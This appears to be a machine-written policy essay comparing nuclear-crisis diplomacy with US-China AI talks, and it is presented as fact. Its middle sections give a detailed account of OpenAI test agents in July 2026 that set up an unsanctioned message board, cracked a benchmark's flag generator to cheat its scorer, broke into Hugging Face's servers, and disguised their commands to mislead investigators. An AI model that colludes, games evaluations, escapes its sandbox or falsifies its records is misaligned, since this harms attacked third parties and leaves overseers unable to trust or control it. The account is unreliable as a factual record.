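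Every nuclear crisis so far has ended without nuclear war, so historians can study only leaders who stopped in time and who may have been unusually cautious or lucky. Starting the comparison in 1962 introduces another bias because it leaves out the U-2 incident of 1960 and the Berlin crisis of 1961, which both damaged the test ban talks. A full count would also include the threats against China in the 1950s, which produced a new nuclear power instead of an agreement.

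A prediction made before the outcome is known avoids some of these problems. In October 2022, after Vladimir Putin had threatened to use nuclear weapons over Ukraine, Buchleiter compared the situation with the Cuban crisis and saw some reason to hope that the danger would eventually lead to steps to reduce nuclear risks. But Russia suspended its participation in New START four months later, and Perry World House finds that nuclear-armed states have responded to the growing danger by investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin did promise a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their declaration came just over four years after Putin's threats, almost the same interval as between Able Archer and the INF Treaty. The timing is equally weak evidence in both cases that the danger was the cause.

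## Whether AI crises would lead to agreements in the same way

The nuclear cases suggest that a crisis leads to an agreement more easily when both sides fear the same danger, both know what happened, a few governments control the technology, someone has already drafted terms, and each side can check what the other is doing. The Cuban Missile Crisis and the test ban came closest to meeting all five conditions. The best test of these conditions for artificial intelligence so far came in July 2026, when AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. About two months later, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents.

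### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that can run commands and use software tools for long periods without a person directing each step. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent has to attack a program and capture a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment.

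*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 8 July one agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board on an internal file store that other agents could reach. Within hours, more than 50 agents had posted there and worked out how the test generated its flags, which let them find the answer to any task. Their written reasoning shows that they still expected an automatic scorer to fail them for cheating.

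One agent found login details for Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The agent later designed a malicious dataset that made the site's server release unrelated files. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board between 7 and 13 July, 700 joined the attack. The reason they gave most often was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

No government ordered the July attack. According to Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, OpenAI attributed the breach to a systemic failure of security and of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In October 1962, Kennedy could demand that Khrushchev remove the missiles from Cuba because Khrushchev had sent them, but a government trying to stop the July attack would have had to find the engineers who could shut the agents down.

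### Who was frightened

OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face by 22 July. Baeza Garcia (2026, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*) reported new calls for regulation that day. Revell (2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*) reported that the White House was monitoring the incident, and Combs (2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*) reported that the FBI declined to comment.

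Anthropic, a rival company, then disclosed that some of its own models had hacked into three companies' systems. By 6 August politicians in both parties were attacking the government's limited response, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, called for at least rudimentary regulation. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, said Trump had been "AWOL". Trump said he was looking at controls on AI, but by 22 September he was defending his hands-off policy and dismissing predictions of doom, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*. He argued mainly that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

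The people who were most alarmed therefore had little power to negotiate with Beijing. In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to war themselves and had the power to make an agreement. China's leaders had even less reason than Trump to feel threatened in July, because the agents belonged to an American company and the investigators described no attack on a Chinese target.

The US and Chinese governments share some fears about AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, finds that both worry about AI systems influencing decisions to use nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. But Beijing also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, so the two governments may describe AI's risks in similar terms but have partly different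 worries.

A worse incident might frighten both governments. If American AI agents disabled a Chinese bank, for example, leaders in Beijing would take the danger seriously, but they might also suspect a deliberate attack and respond angrily, as Brezhnev did to the alert of 1973.

### What outsiders could find out

Two American research groups, METR (2026) and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, and the company invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in their data. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Their report and OpenAI's own came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

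This was quick and fairly open compared with the nuclear crises. The American government kept its main report on the 1983 war scare secret for 25 years. But OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a narrow scope for the investigation. Almost all the data covered a single week, although agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May and OpenAI's own systems remained compromised after 13 July. The investigators did not assess the company's safeguards or how far the agents had got into its systems. They could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. To read the transcripts, they relied heavily on other OpenAI models, including one that had taken part in the attack.

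The agents had also interfered with the evidence. In more than 96 transcripts, over 7 per cent of the total, an agent ran one command while making it look as if it was running another. The cases the investigators found were easy to spot, and they saw no agent succeed in changing the original records. More capable agents might interfere more successfully.

Kennedy had evidence about Cuba from his own aircraft and did not have to trust the Soviet government, whereas a foreign government that wanted to know what happened in July 2026 would have had to trust OpenAI. If the target had been Chinese, the Chinese government would have had to decide whether to believe an American company's assurance that nobody had ordered the attack, and could not easily have checked it.

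### Companies, governments and chips

The governments that signed the test ban owned their bombs and decided when to test them, whereas private companies control the development and release of the leading American AI systems. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that these companies can alter global security faster than governments and international organisations can write rules.

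The American government's control over AI developers is weak in some respects. In June 2026 it said it would ask developers to submit models with advanced hacking abilities for testing before release, but the tests are voluntary and would cover only a few models. Earlier that year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which ruptured its relations with the government. If the United States promised China that American models would behave in a certain way, it would need new laws or the companies' cooperation to keep the promise.

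Some conditions make an AI agreement easier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the United States and China as the first and second AI powers, so two governments could settle much of an agreement between them. Both can regulate companies on their own territory, and the United States already restricts which advanced chips China may buy. Because private companies own the technology, an AI agreement would take longer to carry out than the test ban did, but it is still possible.

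### Drafts and checks

Researchers had proposed ways to share information about AI risks well before the break-in. CNAS (2021), a think tank in Washington, recommended confidence-building measures that included notifying other countries about military AI systems. An article in Lawfare later suggested modelling US-China measures on the hotline agreement of 1963 and the accidents agreement of 1971. It also warned that measures written for current models might stay relevant for only a few months.

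These proposals cover communication, and the two governments have announced nothing that resembles the draft test ban treaties of August 1962. The closest they have come to an agreed text on AI is a sentence about human control. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 China's official account of the summit with Trump included the broader statement that "AI must be kept under human control".

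Two countries could not easily verify each other's promises to let only people choose missile targets. A missile looks the same in flight whether a person or a program chose its target, and an army could change the program after an inspection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that some researchers would instead monitor advanced chips, as governments track nuclear material. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make. But knowing where the chips are does not show what they are computing, and an inspector who could find that out might also learn how the models work.

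Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that governments will refuse inspections that reveal so much. Hatz cites a study of cooperation on nuclear safety that also found that the more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to trust each other before they would share it. OpenAI kept its most important model from American investigators it had invited, and it would presumably show less to inspectors from China.

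### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported on 11 July that former American officials supported the talks partly because Washington would gain insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Eisenhower valued inspections in the Soviet Union for much the same reason, which is why Khrushchev refused them.

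On the weekend of 19 and 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York. The Americans proposed a dialogue in which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. The exchange took place during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Xi then visited Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a list of results that included a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical except that the Chinese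 one says "AI" where the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House had said that both sides agreed to use the new term.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Two days later, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That description emphasises progress more than danger.

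Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day they and Putin issued their declaration on nuclear war. The hour-long meeting came during a new dispute over AI chips, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent abroad.

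AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports how Bessent described the main result on AI in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a small drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Bessent did not explain what involvement means. It could mean that an officer chooses every target, approves a list that a program drew up, or merely has the power to stop an attack.

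In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. AsiaOne reported no comment from him on the incident channel or the dialogue, whose next exchange was due by November.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington had cut back the summit's formal agenda. AI will have to compete for attention there with tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

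### Whether the break-in led to the channel

OpenAI had disclosed the break-in by 22 July, and the White House announced the channel 65 days after that date. As in the nuclear cases, a short interval is weak evidence that one event caused the other. The two governments had already agreed in May, two months before the break-in, to hold AI talks.

The break-in may still have influenced what they talked about. In May they agreed to discuss AI safety in general. In September, after agents from two American companies had attacked other companies' systems, American officials proposed a way to report incidents. The announcement also followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation. If the break-in did influence the talks, this would resemble the history of the hotline, which both governments had proposed before the Cuban crisis and adopted on its own afterwards.

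Bessent's public explanation does not mention the break-in. Lonergan quotes him as saying that, as with any cross-border activity, it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The idea of an AI hotline also predates the break-in. The evidence for the break-in's influence would be stronger if a record showed that one of the governments had rejected an incident channel before July and changed its mind because of the attack. Without such a record, it is plausible that the break-in influenced the channel, but it does not explain the dialogue well.

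### The channel and the hotline

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They could still reduce the risk of accidental escalation, but they do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

The hotline did not limit weapons either. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) reports that the American working paper that led to it addressed the risk of war through "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". But the hotline agreement included technical details and a division of costs, while the White House and the State Council each described the AI channel in one sentence.

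The hotline also did not need a definition of an emergency, because a leader could send a message whenever he wanted. A channel for incidents needs a definition, or at least a shared understanding, of what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to qualify or what each government would tell the other. The accidents agreement of 1971 is a better model than the hotline for this purpose, because it listed the events that each side had to report.

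The July break-in shows how hard it is to define when a warning is due. Washington might have warned Beijing in May, when agents began using unauthorised message boards, on 8 July, when the new board appeared, or only when agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In each case, it would have needed OpenAI to notice the problem and report it. A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials ignored them, while a high one could delay the warning until after the damage. A rival would also learn from each alert which defences had just failed.

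Governments could also use the AI channel to send false messages. In 1962 Moscow used private contacts to deny that it was sending missiles to Cuba. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could similarly blame an agent that had escaped control, and the July investigation showed that outsiders would find this hard to disprove.

Washington and Beijing already had other emergency links. War on the Rocks dates the first, a secure telephone line between the presidents, to 1998. The governments agreed on a defence telephone link in 2008. Their promise in September to speed up work on military crisis communications suggests they did not think these links were enough.

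### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is useful throughout the economy. AI is also digital, hard to detect, and developed by private companies. It changes quickly and unpredictably, and experts disagree about its dangers. Most of these differences make an agreement harder to reach or verify.

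Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are very different. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing rivalry, and its failures can be as informative as its successes. One such failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. One researcher believes Moscow rejected it because it would have preserved American dominance. China might see an AI treaty the same way if it protected an American lead.

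In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026), the political scientist Justin Canfil offers a reason why governments might act too late. Canfil observes that arms control mostly covers technology that at least one side already has. A country that is ahead keeps its work secret so that others cannot copy it, but its rivals keep secrets too, so it cannot tell how close they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually in use or nearly ready.

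As an invented example, suppose a lead is worth 2 points a year to the country that has it, and that country loses 10 points in the arms race that follows when a rival catches up. If it expects to lead for eight years, it expects to gain 16 points and lose 10, so it refuses an early ban. But if the lead lasts only three years, it gains only 6 points and would have been better off with the ban. Canfil concludes that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted governments that suspect their lead will be short. He supports this with case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems and with data on agreements since 1850.

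The American decision to deploy MIRVs fits this pattern fairly well, since Kissinger and his colleagues did not expect the Soviets to have accurate missiles soon. Bessent's remark in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips suggests similar confidence. But companies sell their AI models, so rivals can test them and see roughly how far ahead the leader is, which they could not do with a secret weapon. Canfil's argument is therefore weaker when applied to models on the market, but not when applied to those that companies keep to themselves, such as the main model in the July attack.

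Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, cites Canfil's work but thinks people often overstate such obstacles. It argues that the speed of AI progress matters less than how quickly armed forces can adopt AI. They must first change their training, doctrine and routines, so an agreement reached now would cover military capabilities that will still be developing for years. Private ownership may even help, because companies' standards and testing methods are partly public and negotiators can refer to them more easily than to classified programmes.

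This reply is convincing for nuclear command, where armed forces change slowly and both governments already say they want humans in control, but less so for accidents at AI companies. No army had adopted OpenAI's agents, yet they worked out how to defeat their test within four hours, and hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face within days.
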